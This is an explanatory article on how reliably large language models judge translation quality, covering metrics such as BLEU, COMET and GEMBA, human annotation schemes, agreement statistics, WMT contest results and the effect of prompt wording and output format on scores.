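# How Reliable Are Large Language Models as Judges of Translation Quality? The Effects of Prompt, Role and Judge Model

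## What does an LLM judge of translation do, and what would make it reliable?

An LLM judge of translation is a large language model (LLM) prompted to rate a translation, pick the better of two, or mark the errors in one. Developers use such judges to compare translation systems and to find machine translations that can be released without human review. Human experts used to do most of this work, but they are slow and expensive. An LLM costs little and will almost always return a number when prompted for one. That number should depend on the quality of the translation, but it may also depend on the wording of the prompt, the role the prompt assigns to the judge, and the choice of model, and it is difficult to know which of these affect it.

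### From word overlap to prompted models

Translation is hard to score because a sentence has many good translations and nobody has a full list of them. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) gives three professional English translations of one Chinese sentence, all of them acceptable. The same thing is translated as "a guide to action", "the guiding principle" and "the practical guide for the army".

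Their metric, BLEU, deals with this variety by counting how many of a translation's words and phrases, up to four words long, also occur in at least one reference translation (a human translation supplied for comparison). It caps the credit for repeated words, lowers the score of output that is too short, and gives a result between 0 and 1. A correct phrase gets no credit as a phrase if no reference contains it, so "East Asian economy" loses heavily when every reference has "economy of East Asia". Papineni and colleagues expected such mismatches to average out over a large test set, and they did not trust the score on single sentences. Even a human translator scored only 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four.

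The next step was to learn from human ratings. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) started from a neural network already trained on text in many languages and trained it further on human scores of translations. The network takes in the source, the translation and a reference, and predicts the human score. Another version leaves the reference out of the input, as *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) explains. A translation no longer loses points merely for using a synonym. But the output is still only a number, and the training needs many human ratings.

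In February 2023, two Microsoft researchers tested whether OpenAI's GPT models could judge translations without being trained for the task. Their method, GEMBA, described in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023), prompts a model to score each segment (a sentence or short passage) and averages the scores for each translation system. GPT-2 and the smallest GPT-3 model produced nothing usable, and the next two sizes did about as well as guessing. The method worked with GPT-3.5 and later models. Given a reference translation, GPT-4 put pairs of translation systems in the same order as expert annotators 89.8% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the 2022 version of COMET and 70.8% for BLEU.

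In a follow-up that October, *GEMBA-MQM*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) had GPT-4 list the errors in a translation instead of scoring it outright. Their prompt uses the same three worked examples for every language pair, so nobody has to prepare new ones. They also told researchers to be careful with the method because OpenAI can change or withdraw the model, and its training data may include the test sets used to grade it.

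It is now common to prompt LLMs to judge translations. The annual Conference on Machine Translation, WMT (2026), lists GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash among the baselines for its evaluation contest, alongside BLEU and COMET.

### The human schemes behind the prompts

LLM judges mostly work from instructions that people first wrote for human annotators, and two schemes matter most.

In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), the annotator highlights each error and gives it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A formula computes the score from these labels. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) set the usual weights in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They fixed a minor error at 1 point, tried values from 1 to 10 for a major one, and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping rankings stable and telling systems apart. Minor punctuation errors got 0.1,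 since they rarely affect the meaning and software can correct them. A punctuation error that changes the meaning, such as dropping the comma from "Let's eat, grandma", keeps the full weight.

ESA (Error Span Annotation) is cheaper than MQM. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) dropped MQM's error categories in *Error Span Annotation*. The annotator marks each error as major or minor, then chooses a score from 0 to 100 with the marks still in view. One reason for the change was that MQM adds up the penalties for errors. A passage with two major errors scores −10, and the same passage printed twice in a row scores −20, although the translation is no worse.

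The newest variant shows annotators several translations at once. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), showing three side by side cut the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and annotators also disagreed less. WMT adopted this protocol for its 2026 human scores.

### One translation, judged three ways

Take an invented case. The German source is *Der Chef hat mir gestern gekündigt, obwohl ich immer pünktlich war*: the boss fired the speaker yesterday, although the speaker was always on time. A system translates it as *The boss has promoted me yesterday , although I was allways on time.*

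With a **direct score**, the prompt asks for one number. GEMBA's least constrained prompt defines 0 as no meaning preserved and 100 as perfect meaning and grammar. If the judge returns 35, we can't tell how much the disastrous verb and the typo each lowered the score, and it is not obvious what 35 means. The contrastive ESA guidelines give human annotators more help by describing each band of scores. For example, 25 to 40 is for text that needs a major rewrite.

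In a **choice between two**, the judge also sees a rival translation, say *My boss fired me yesterday, although I was always on time*, and returns "B". According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), pairwise judging tends to agree better with people because the judge can compare the two texts directly. A known defect is position bias, which means that the verdict can depend on which translation comes first. The usual remedy is to run both orders. *FiRE* (2026) measures position consistency, the share of pairs for which the verdict stays the same when the order is swapped. *TransEvalnia* (2025) reports a strong order effect outside LLMs too, in MT-Ranker, an earlier system for ranking translations.

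Pairwise comparison also takes many more calls than direct scoring. Preferences can run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), so the safe course is to compare every pair. Twelve translations make 66 pairs, or 132 calls if each pair is judged in both orders, while direct scoring needs 12. And a preference for B doesn't show whether either translation is good.

With **marked errors**, the judge returns a list and a program does the sum. These are the weights that WMT (2025) used:

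| Marked words | Problem | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| promoted | opposite of what happened | major | −5 |
| has | wrong tense with "yesterday" | minor | −1 |
| allways | spelling | minor | −1 |
| space before the comma | punctuation | minor punctuation | −0.1 |
| **Total** | | | **−7.1** |

This is the most informative of the three because a reader can check each line. But the total depends on how good the list is. One of Kocmi and colleagues' real examples translates "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German with a verb that means entering data, not entering a place. The wrong verb led to the wrong auxiliary, so the annotator marked one mistake in two places. The formula deducts 10 points if both marks count as major, whereas the annotator gave the translation 70 out of 100.

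The 2025 rules can also score a long, bad translation below no translation at all, because an untranslated segment gets a fixed −25 while a segment with six major errors gets −30. Freitag and colleagues had avoided this by letting annotators mark at most five errors per segment.

### The parts of a judge configuration

A judge configuration is a model together with its prompt, rating scale, output format and sampling settings. The phrase "GPT-4 as a judge" specifies only the model. In the table below, the first six rows of the middle column make up a short prompt, and the last three are settings outside the prompt.

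| Part | Example | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "You are a professional German–English translator." | who the judge is supposed to be |
| Task | "Find every error in the translation." | which of the three kinds of judging |
| Material | the source and the translation; perhaps a reference or the whole document | what the judge can compare |
| Criteria and scale | "Major: the meaning changes. Minor: it does not." | what counts, and how much |
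| Worked examples | three translations with their errors already marked | how strict to be, and how the answer should look |
| Output format | "One error per line: severity, category, exact words." | whether a program can read the answer |
| Model | exact name and version | |
| Sampling | temperature 0, one run | how much chance enters the answer |
| Processing | discard malformed lines, apply the weights | how the text becomes a score |

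Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words; at 0 the model always takes the most likely one. Researchers are not always free to choose the temperature. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026) ran three open models at 0 but Google's Gemini 3 Flash at 1, because Gemini's documentation advises against a lower setting. A later version of GEMBA-MQM allows randomness and averages ten runs.

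The choices in the last row can decide the result. Guttmann and colleagues' program discarded duplicate errors and any error that quoted words not found in the translation. On Czech–German text, this removed 7% of the errors that Gemini marked and half of the roughly 44,000 that the open model Qwen3 marked. Without the filter, Qwen3 would have been a much harsher judge with the same prompt. The output format also matters. As Jawade and Wolfe (2026) point out in *TQLite*, the GEMBA-MQM prompt never describes its output format and leaves the model to infer it from the examples, so anyone who reuses the prompt has to write rules for reading the output.

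### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a measurement stays when someone repeats it or when conditions that shouldn't matter change. Validity is how well the measurement captures the quality it is meant to measure, and a judge can be reliable without being valid.

Suppose experts score three translations 90, 60 and 30, and an LLM judge scores them 70, 80 and 95. The judge gives exactly the same scores on ten further runs, so it is perfectly repeatable, but it ranks the translations in reverse order. Perhaps its scores rise with length and the worst translation is also the longest. Rerunning the judge would not reveal this, and averaging its scores would not correct it. A second judge scores the best translation 82, then 97, then 91. It is less repeatable but far more useful, and averaging helps because its scores vary around the experts' score of 90.

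Something close to the first case happened during the development of GEMBA-MQM. An early version of the prompt included an error category for local conventions, such as currency and date formats. Given a Czech sentence about a ticket price, the GPT model flagged the correct translation "Admission to the monument is 16.50 Euros" as a currency error. Kocmi and Federmann guessed that the euro looked out of place because the Czech Republic does not use it. Across fifteen languages, 32% of all marked errors fell into this category. After they deleted the category from the prompt, about half of those errors appeared under other labels and the other half disappeared.

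In their earlier paper, the same two researchers reran one configuration at temperature 0 and got the same answers. This tests only whether the judge repeats its answers under identical conditions. A score should also stay the same after a harmless rewording of the prompt or a swap in the order of two translations, which temperature 0 does not guarantee.

Testing a judge's validity requires an outside standard, normally expert ratings, but those ratings are inconsistent. In the larger of Zouhar and colleagues' two experiments, two professional translators scoring the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points out of 100 on average, and one translator scoring it twice differed by 8 to 14. Error counts vary even more. When Kocmi and colleagues repeated an MQM annotation of English–German translations with new annotators, they marked 0.53 errors per segment, compared with the original team's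 3.37.

The choice of human raters can change the conclusion. Freitag and colleagues re-examined ten English–German entries from the 2020 WMT contest, three of which were human translations. The official ratings had placed one of the human translations last, but professional translators using MQM ranked all three in the top three places. Anyone reporting that an LLM judge "matches human ratings" therefore needs to say who the raters were.

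### Measuring agreement

Three families of statistics do most of the work in this field. Suppose experts and a judge have each scored many segments from four translation systems, with these averages:

| System | Experts | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 93 |
| Q | 84 | 88 |
| R | 80 | 89 |
| S | 71 | 80 |

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the experts' order. Four systems make six pairs, and the judge reverses only Q and R, so its accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Random guessing would get about 50%, so an accuracy in the sixties is not far above chance.

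*Rank correlation* runs from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). Kendall's tau uses the same pairs. With no ties it is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}} = \frac{5-1}{6} \approx 0.67.$$

Spearman's rho works from the distance between ranks. The judge ranks Q third where the experts have it second, and R second where they have it third. The squared differences sum to 2, and

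$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4\,(4^2-1)} = 0.80.$$

The same set of scores therefore yields 83%, 0.67 or 0.80 depending on the statistic, so figures from different statistics should not be compared directly. The judge also scores every system higher than the experts do, which none of the three statistics measures. This is harmless for ranking systems, but it matters a good deal to anyone who publishes every translation that scores above 85.

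The example is at system level, where each figure is an average over many segments. At segment level, the judge has to rank different translations of the same sentence, and ties become a problem. When GPT-4 scored without a reference in the first GEMBA experiments, about 60% of all its scores were exactly 95. Two translations that both get 95 are tied even if an expert sees a clear difference. A judge can still rank systems well when its scores give very little information about any one sentence, because the averages can still differ. If one system gets 95 on seven segments out of ten and 80 on the rest, and another gets 95 on five and 80 on five, their averages are 90.5 and 87.5.

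WMT's main statistics in 2025 were refinements of pairwise accuracy. The segment-level version gives credit for correctly predicted ties, counting score differences below a tuned threshold as ties. The system-level version gives partial credit based on how closely the judge's statistical confidence in each ranking matches the humans'.

*Chance-corrected agreement* is for labels, such as "acceptable" and "not acceptable". Two raters who both say "acceptable" nearly all the time will agree often without looking at the text. Cohen's kappa takes that into account:

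$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Krippendorff's alpha extends this idea to more than two raters, missing ratings and numerical scales.

Suppose an expert and a judge label 100 translations. Both accept 45, both reject 45, and they disagree on 10, with each accepting five that the other rejects. Observed agreement is 0.90, chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa is 0.80. In a second batch, where most translations are good, both accept 90, both reject none, and they disagree on 10 in the same way. Observed agreement is still 0.90, but each rater now accepts 95% of the translations, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905)/0.095, or about −0.05.

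Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it occurs in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who gave yes-or-no verdicts on 60 eyes. They agreed on 53, but kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of those 53 verdicts were "yes". If the agreed verdicts had been split 27 to 26, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.77. The same problem can arise with LLM judges that give most translations a score of 95.

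It is tempting to dismiss a low kappa of this kind as an artefact, and I don't think that is quite right.

In the second batch, the expert and the judge never rated the same translation bad. Their 90% agreement came entirely from easy cases that both rated good, so it isn't evidence that the judge can catch a bad translation. The ten disputed items are too few to be strong evidence that it can't. Publishing the four counts behind the kappa and testing the judge on a batch with enough bad translations would fix this.

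## How closely do LLM judges match expert ratings of ordinary text?

LLM judges agree fairly well with human raters about which translation system is better overall. They are much worse at scoring a single passage, and worse still at finding the errors in it. The best evidence comes from WMT's annual contest, which compares automatic evaluators of every kind with the same human ratings.

The latest round ended in October 2026. Its organisers titled their findings paper "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*. Guttmann and colleagues had already argued that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are a workable substitute for the large commercial ones.

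Comparing 2026 scores with earlier ones would be risky because WMT changed a lot. It went from 16 language pairs to 21, adopted contrastive ESA, and planned to use references that were either edited machine output or generated automatically. It also added a task in which the evaluator decides whether each segment is free of errors and can be released unchanged. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, entered a judge built on GPT-5.4. They had to choose a cut-off score without knowing whether annotators under the new scheme would score like those under the old one, so they looked for a prompt whose results changed little when the cut-off moved.

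### The 2025 contest

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) tested 48 evaluators on translations from English into 13 languages, including Czech, Japanese, Bhojpuri and Maasai, and on three language pairs without English. The texts were news, short stories, social media posts and video transcripts. A program selected texts it predicted would be hard to translate, and most segments were as long as a paragraph. About 20 systems translated the texts for each language pair.

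Human annotators scored 14 of the pairs with ESA, on a scale where 0 meant "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect". Two annotators judged each of these translations, but the second set of scores arrived late, so most of the published results use only the first. The other two pairs, Japanese–Chinese and English–Korean, had MQM annotations.

Twelve of the evaluators were off-the-shelf LLMs, all given the same ESA-style prompt with no worked examples and no reference translation. The table shows selected results, averaged over the 14 language pairs that had references. Both columns use the refined versions of pairwise accuracy, so higher is better.

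| Evaluator | What it is | Ranking systems | Scoring segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM with the standard prompt | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | OpenAI's o3, shown the reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM with the standard prompt | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | GPT-4.1 mini with a GEMBA prompt | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | compares meaning with the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | counts character sequences shared with the reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
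| COMET-22 | learned metric | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | learned metric that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Mistral 7B | small LLM with the standard prompt | 0.527 | 0.274 |

GPT-4.1 came first at ranking systems, but on single segments it scored below chrF, which only counts matching strings of letters. It also scored slightly below Sentinel-cand, a control metric that can't check a translation's meaning because it isn't given the source.

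Part of the LLMs' lead over learned metrics in the system column arises because some developers tune their translation systems to score well on metrics such as COMET, which makes those metrics overrate the output. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems likely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 while GPT-4.1 hardly changed (0.840), which cut GPT-4.1's lead by about half.

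The segment column is harder to interpret because random guessing would score about 0.40, not 0.5. Another control metric, Sentinel-src, uses only the source text, so it gives every translation of a passage the same score. Its result of 0.193 can therefore come only from pairs that the annotators also scored equally. Someone who guessed at random and never predicted a tie would get half of the remaining pairs right.

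Claude 4 ranks whole systems so well that it is unlikely to be worse than chance at comparing two passages. Its score of 0.352 is more likely the result of giving many translations the same round number, which gets no credit whenever the annotators saw a difference. GEMBA-v2's score of 0.533 fits this explanation, because it uses a smaller model than GPT-4.1 but averages ten runs, which breaks most ties. The string-matching baselines also had a professional reference to compare against, which the off-the-shelf LLMs did not.

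### Why averages are easier to get right

Suppose that system A's translation of every passage is truly 2 points better than system B's. A judge's score for any one translation misses the true value by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The difference between two such scores then has a standard deviation of 15√2, or about 21.2 points, and a 2-point advantage mostly disappears in it. Averaging over $n$ passages divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so the chance that the judge puts A first is

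$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2\sqrt{n}}{21.2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With one passage this gives 54%, with 100 passages 83%, and with 400 passages 97%.

Averaging reduces only random errors. If the judge also gives B 3 extra points on every passage, perhaps because it overrates B's style, A looks 1 point worse than B. Adding passages then makes the wrong ranking more likely, raising the chance that the judge puts B first from 83% with 400 passages to 97% with 1,600.

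The same arithmetic may explain why chrF and GPT-4.1 swap places between the two columns. chrF gives finely graded scores but always favours wording close to the reference, and averaging can't remove that bias. The LLMs' scores are coarser but perhaps less biased. Lavie and colleagues call the strength of the old baselines surprising and say it needs more analysis. They ruled out the system-level statistic as the cause, since the order barely changed when they replaced it with plain pairwise accuracy.

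### Finding the errors

The usual score for error detection is F1, which combines precision (the share of the text marked by the judge that is wrong) with recall (the share of the wrong text that the judge marked). If an annotator marks 20 characters and the judge marks 30, 10 of them the same, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.40.

The best entries in the 2025 contest, all of them LLM judges, reached an F1 of 9–13%, compared with 47% for a second human annotator. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) cite these figures in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* and report a similar gap in their own tests at Apple. They gave four LLMs an adapted version of human annotators' instructions. On the 2025 WMT data, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.18, compared with 0.43 for pairs of human annotators.

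Results on older data look better. On WMT's 2023 MQM annotations, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.39, compared with 0.43 for people. But those annotations had been public long enough that the models may have seen them in training.

LLM judges fall short mostly on minor errors. On the 2023 data, Gemini nearly matched the human annotators on major errors (0.43 against 0.45) but did about half as well on minor ones (0.17 against 0.33). Almaghout and colleagues note that minor errors matter more as translation improves, because the best systems make few others. For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) planned to weight a minor error at a quarter of a major one, which should reduce the effect of this weakness.

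LLMs are also bad at giving the position of an error in the text. Almaghout and colleagues had each model quote every error and give its position, but at least 80% of the positions didn't match the quoted words, so the researchers had to search the text for the words instead. None of the four models they tested was among the strongest available by late 2026, so a newer judge may well do better.

Human annotators also miss errors. Using the *RATE* scheme from *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled professional translators marked errors in translations that WMT's annotators had already checked. The WMT annotators had found only 21% of the errors the professionals marked. Two automatic systems, one of them GPT-4o with the GEMBA-MQM prompt, found 33–44%, still less than the 52% found by a separate group of human ESA annotators. A judge may therefore lose points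 for correctly marking an error that WMT's annotators missed.

### Compared with how well people agree

Human raters disagree so much that it is fairer to test whether an LLM judge agrees with them as well as they agree with each other than to expect it to match any one of them perfectly. Almaghout and colleagues tested this by replacing one human annotator at a time with the LLM and recalculating Krippendorff's alpha.

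In the 2025 ESA data, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the four models, agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other in 8 of 44 combinations of language pair and text type. It did significantly worse in 20, and there was no clear difference in the other 16.

An LLM judge may agree with human annotators more than they agree with each other when the human ratings are unreliable. In Apple's own MQM data for English–Hindi and English–Thai, the two rounds of human annotation had an alpha near or below zero, and Gemini agreed with one round far more than with the other, so one of the rounds was probably faulty. Almaghout and colleagues suggest using LLMs to spot such cases, but warn that outperforming unreliable annotators doesn't prove a model can replace them. Nearly all the alphas in the ESA data, human and machine, fell below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even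 tentative conclusions.

*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026) reports a more favourable result for translations made for a stated audience and purpose. For example, "I am glad that you agree" needs the casual French *tu* in a sarcastic message to a friend, but a system that was not told the audience or purpose chose the formal *vous*. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, gave each translation two scores from 0 to 100, one for preserving the meaning and one for suiting the audience. Native speakers rated 160 items in each of five languages on the same two scales.

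The table shows Pearson's *r*, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. The last column gives *r* between the scores from XCOMET-XL, a learned metric, and the human scores for meaning.

| Language | Judge, meaning | Judge, audience | XCOMET-XL, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.867 | 0.820 | 0.562 |
| Indonesian | 0.867 | 0.748 | 0.270 |
| Ukrainian | 0.803 | 0.570 | 0.613 |
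| Javanese | 0.736 | 0.658 | 0.621 |
| Khmer | 0.731 | 0.535 | 0.513 |

These are strong results for single sentences, and the judge beat the learned metric in every language. It was less reliable at judging tone, which can make a translation fail even when every word is correct. One annotator gave a Khmer sentence 100 for meaning and 50 for audience, commenting, "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh".

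Merx and colleagues say that the judge matches or surpasses typical agreement between human ESA annotators (*r* = 0.48). This comparison is weaker than it sounds because the 0.48 comes from Kocmi and colleagues' ESA experiment, which used different texts and annotators. Pearson's *r* also rises when a set mixes very good and very bad translations, which are easy to tell apart. A second human rating of the same 160 items would have allowed a direct comparison.

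### Languages with little data

The clearest failure in the 2025 data involves Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, instead of the Egyptian Arabic the task required. Human annotators gave these translations a zero and agreed closely with one another (alpha above 0.90). Almaghout and colleagues' prompt told the LLMs to give them a zero too, but the models scored them highly because the meaning was accurate. Alpha between the models and the humans was negative.

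Lavie and colleagues examined the same problem by measuring how well each evaluator identified disastrous translations, defined as those the first annotator scored below 10. They used the cut-off that worked best for each evaluator. For Egyptian Arabic, the second human annotator had an F1 of 98%, GPT-4.1 84% and Claude 4 77%. Claude 4 was only one point above Sentinel-src, which does not use the translation at all. When 60% of the translations are disastrous, flagging every translation gives an F1 of 75%.

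Results differed in other languages. In Serbian, where some systems used the Latin alphabet although the task required Cyrillic, GPT-4.1 had some success, scoring 74% compared with 86% for the human annotator and 8% for Sentinel-src. In Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, GPT-4.1 scored 39% and Claude 4 scored 61%, compared with 78% for the human. In Icelandic, GPT-4.1 scored higher than the human annotator, 54% to 46%.

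For Maasai, Almaghout and colleagues found very low agreement between every pair of raters, including the two humans. Without a dependable standard to compare against, it is hard to say how well the LLM judges performed.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured whether LLM judges reach the same verdicts in different languages. The mean Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only about 0.3 across 25 languages. This measures consistency, not correctness, but if the right verdict is the same in every language, a judge that gives different verdicts in different languages must be wrong in at least one of them.

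One alternative for such languages is to collect human ratings and train a metric on them. *SSA-COMET* (2025) did this for African languages, and its metric was competitive with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest LLM judge tested.

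## How much do wording, scale and format change the scores?

Even with the same judge model, changing other settings can change the scores a good deal. Making the prompt clearer or the answer format stricter has lowered some judges' accuracy at ranking translation systems by several percentage points. How much this matters depends on what the scores are for.

Suppose a judge scores two systems, A and B, on two passages, and then someone changes the prompt. The table shows three possible results.

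| | Passage 1: A | Passage 1: B | Passage 2: A | Passage 2: B | Average: A | Average: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 90 | 70 | 80 | 75 | 85 | 72.5 |
| Scores shift | 80 | 60 | 70 | 65 | 75 | 62.5 |
| Segments change order | 95 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 85 | 72.5 |
| Systems change order | 75 | 80 | 70 | 85 | 72.5 | 82.5 |

When every score falls by 10, the rankings stay the same, but a publisher that releases anything scoring 75 or more releases one translation instead of three. When the ranking changes within a passage, B scores higher than A on passage 2, even though the averages stay the same. This affects anyone who picks the best translation of each passage. The prompt affects the overall choice between A and B only when it changes which system ranks higher overall.

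### A clearer prompt and a stricter format

Jawade and Wolfe ran the most detailed test on translations, at Netflix. They used the test set from WMT's 2022 contest, which has about 2,000 source sentences for each of three language pairs (English–German, English–Russian and Chinese–English), drawn from news, social media, conversations and e-commerce. The output of 54 human and machine translation systems provides 106,758 segments to judge, with human MQM ratings as the standard. The judges saw no reference translation, and every prompt contained the same three worked examples.

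Jawade and Wolfe started with the GEMBA-MQM prompt, which uses the word "categories" for both types of error and levels of severity. They rewrote it with a separate list for each and otherwise changed as little as they could. They then added a format instruction, which told the judge either to sort its errors under the headings Critical, Major and Minor or to answer in JSON, a standard data format that programs can read directly. For the last two rows of the table, they put the examples into a single message, and for the last row they also asked for an explanation.

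| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.13% | 82.12% | 87.23% | 84.67% |
| Clarified | 85.87% | 78.10% | 86.86% | 81.39% |
| Clarified, fixed headings | 84.67% | 78.10% | 84.31% | 77.74% |
| Clarified, JSON | 82.48% | 73.72% | 85.04% | 77.37% |
| Fixed headings, examples in one message | 84.31% | 82.48% | 84.67% | 76.28% |
| The same, with an explanation first | 83.21% | 75.55% | 86.50% | 80.66% |

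The figures are the share of system pairs that the judge put in the right order. They are consistent with a total of 274 pairs, so each pair counts for a little under 0.4 points. With the clarified prompt, GPT-4o got about one fewer pair right than with the original, which is negligible, but GPT-4o mini got 11 fewer. With the clarified prompt and JSON, GPT-4o got 10 fewer pairs right than with the original prompt, and GPT-4o mini got 23 fewer.

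Jawade and Wolfe give no margins of error, and each system appears in many of the pairs, so a difference of a point or two means little. Still, all four models did worse with each of the first three variants than with the original prompt, which would be odd if the differences were only noise. The original prompt may have done better because Kocmi and Federmann had revised it after seeing a GPT model's mistakes, whereas Jawade and Wolfe deliberately left their variants untuned.

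The program failed to read well under 1% of the larger models' JSON answers and 1–2% of the smaller models', too few to explain the losses under JSON.

A prompt change could lower accuracy on whole systems but raise it on single segments. When Jawade and Wolfe added the JSON instruction to the clarified prompt, GPT-4o mini's accuracy at ranking systems fell from 78.1% to 73.7%, but its accuracy at ranking translations of the same sentence rose from 50.9% to 52.4%. The format may have reduced random errors in the judge's scores, which averaging across segments removes anyway, but added a bias for or against certain systems, which averaging doesn't remove. Jawade and Wolfe didn't test this explanation, but their result means that a prompt tuned for one of these tasks may be a poor choice for the other.

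People accept strict formats because programs have trouble reading loose ones. With the original prompt, about 10% of GPT-4's answers and 85% of Gemma 3 4B's contained a formatting error, such as a missing severity level or a translation error listed without a proper quotation. Jawade and Wolfe found that small changes to the rules for reading such answers could substantially raise or lower accuracy, even though the answers stayed the same. For example, they started with code that ignored any error listed without a direct quotation from the text, and relaxed it to accept any description. Anyone who publishes a prompt should therefore also publish the code that reads the answers.

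The placement of the worked examples mattered less. GEMBA-MQM presents them as earlier turns of a chat and repeats the full instructions each time. A single message containing everything is shorter and cheaper, and Jawade and Wolfe conclude that it makes no meaningful difference. That is fair for three of their models, but GPT-4o mini gained 12 pairs with the single message, slightly more than it had lost when they clarified the wording.

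Results for explanations are mixed. When Jawade and Wolfe told the judge to explain the errors before listing them, both Gemma models ranked systems better and both GPT models ranked them worse. *Same evaluation, more tokens* (Domhan and Zhu, 2025), a study from Amazon, reports that explanations significantly improved system rankings by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku but made little difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the Amazon study, the judge briefly explains each error just before choosing its category and severity, while in Jawade and Wolfe's study it gives one general explanation at the start. The Amazon version may work better because the judge has to justify each error it marks, but the two studies also used different test data and versions of GPT-4o.

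All of these judge models are old. The versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in the Netflix study date from the summer of 2024, and newer models may handle format instructions better. Jawade and Wolfe tested some stronger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, but with only one prompt, so their results don't show how sensitive those models are to changes in the prompt.

### The same question in other words

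A clarified prompt contains slightly different information from the original, so it tests more than wording. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, isolated wording by giving 25 judges the same question phrased in two ways. The prompts in one pair differ mainly in whether they use "factually correct" or "accurate" to describe a statement. The judges include recent models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, but none from OpenAI. All 880 items are in English and none involves translation, so the results may not carry over, but the method would work for any judge.

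There are four tasks. The judge decides whether a statement is true, rates the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, picks the more relevant of two passages, or picks the better of two responses. Since a model can answer differently even when the prompt is identical, each prompt also ran a second time unchanged. The measure is

$$\Delta = \text{agreement between wordings} - \text{agreement between repeats}.$$

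Claude Haiku, for example, gave the same coherence rating on 99.8% of repeats but only 79.2% of rewordings, a difference (Δ) of −0.206. Averaged over judges, Δ was −0.181 for rating coherence, −0.057 for judging true or false, −0.045 for choosing the better response and −0.034 for choosing the more relevant passage.

The minus signs are no surprise. Let $p_k$ be the probability that a judge gives answer $k$ to an item under the first wording, and $q_k$ the probability under the second. Two runs of the first wording agree with probability $\sum p_k^2$, two runs of the second with probability $\sum q_k^2$, and one run of each with probability $\sum p_k q_k$. The expected difference is therefore

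$$\Delta = \sum_k p_k q_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\right) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2,$$

which is below zero whenever wording makes any difference at all. What matters is the size. Bellibatlu and colleagues treated a loss of less than 0.02 as unimportant in practice. Once they allowed for the fact that models from one company tend to behave alike, only coherence and true-or-false judgements clearly exceeded that level.

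A Δ near zero can make an inconsistent judge look unaffected by wording. DeepSeek V4 Flash, run through one of two providers, gave the same coherence rating on 62.8% of rewordings and 63.0% of repeats. Its Δ was −0.002, but it changed its rating more than a third of the time whether or not the wording changed. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from cases where repeats agree less than 90% of the time.

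Repeatability also depends on how the judge is run. When the researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent harness, which is software that lets a model carry out tasks with less supervision, agreement between repeated coherence ratings fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The harness sent items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature, so it isn't clear which caused the drop. A team that tests its judge one item at a time should test it again before deploying it in batches.

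Some apparent instability comes from a mistake in the test. The team withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark, partly because one of its prompts reversed the meaning of the answers. Most of the prompts used "yes" for an accurate statement, but this one asked whether the text contained factual errors, so the right answer for an accurate statement was "no". A judge that answered both kinds of prompt correctly appeared to contradict itself. Every judge had nearly the same rate of apparent contradictions, which suggested that the fault was in the prompts and not in the models.

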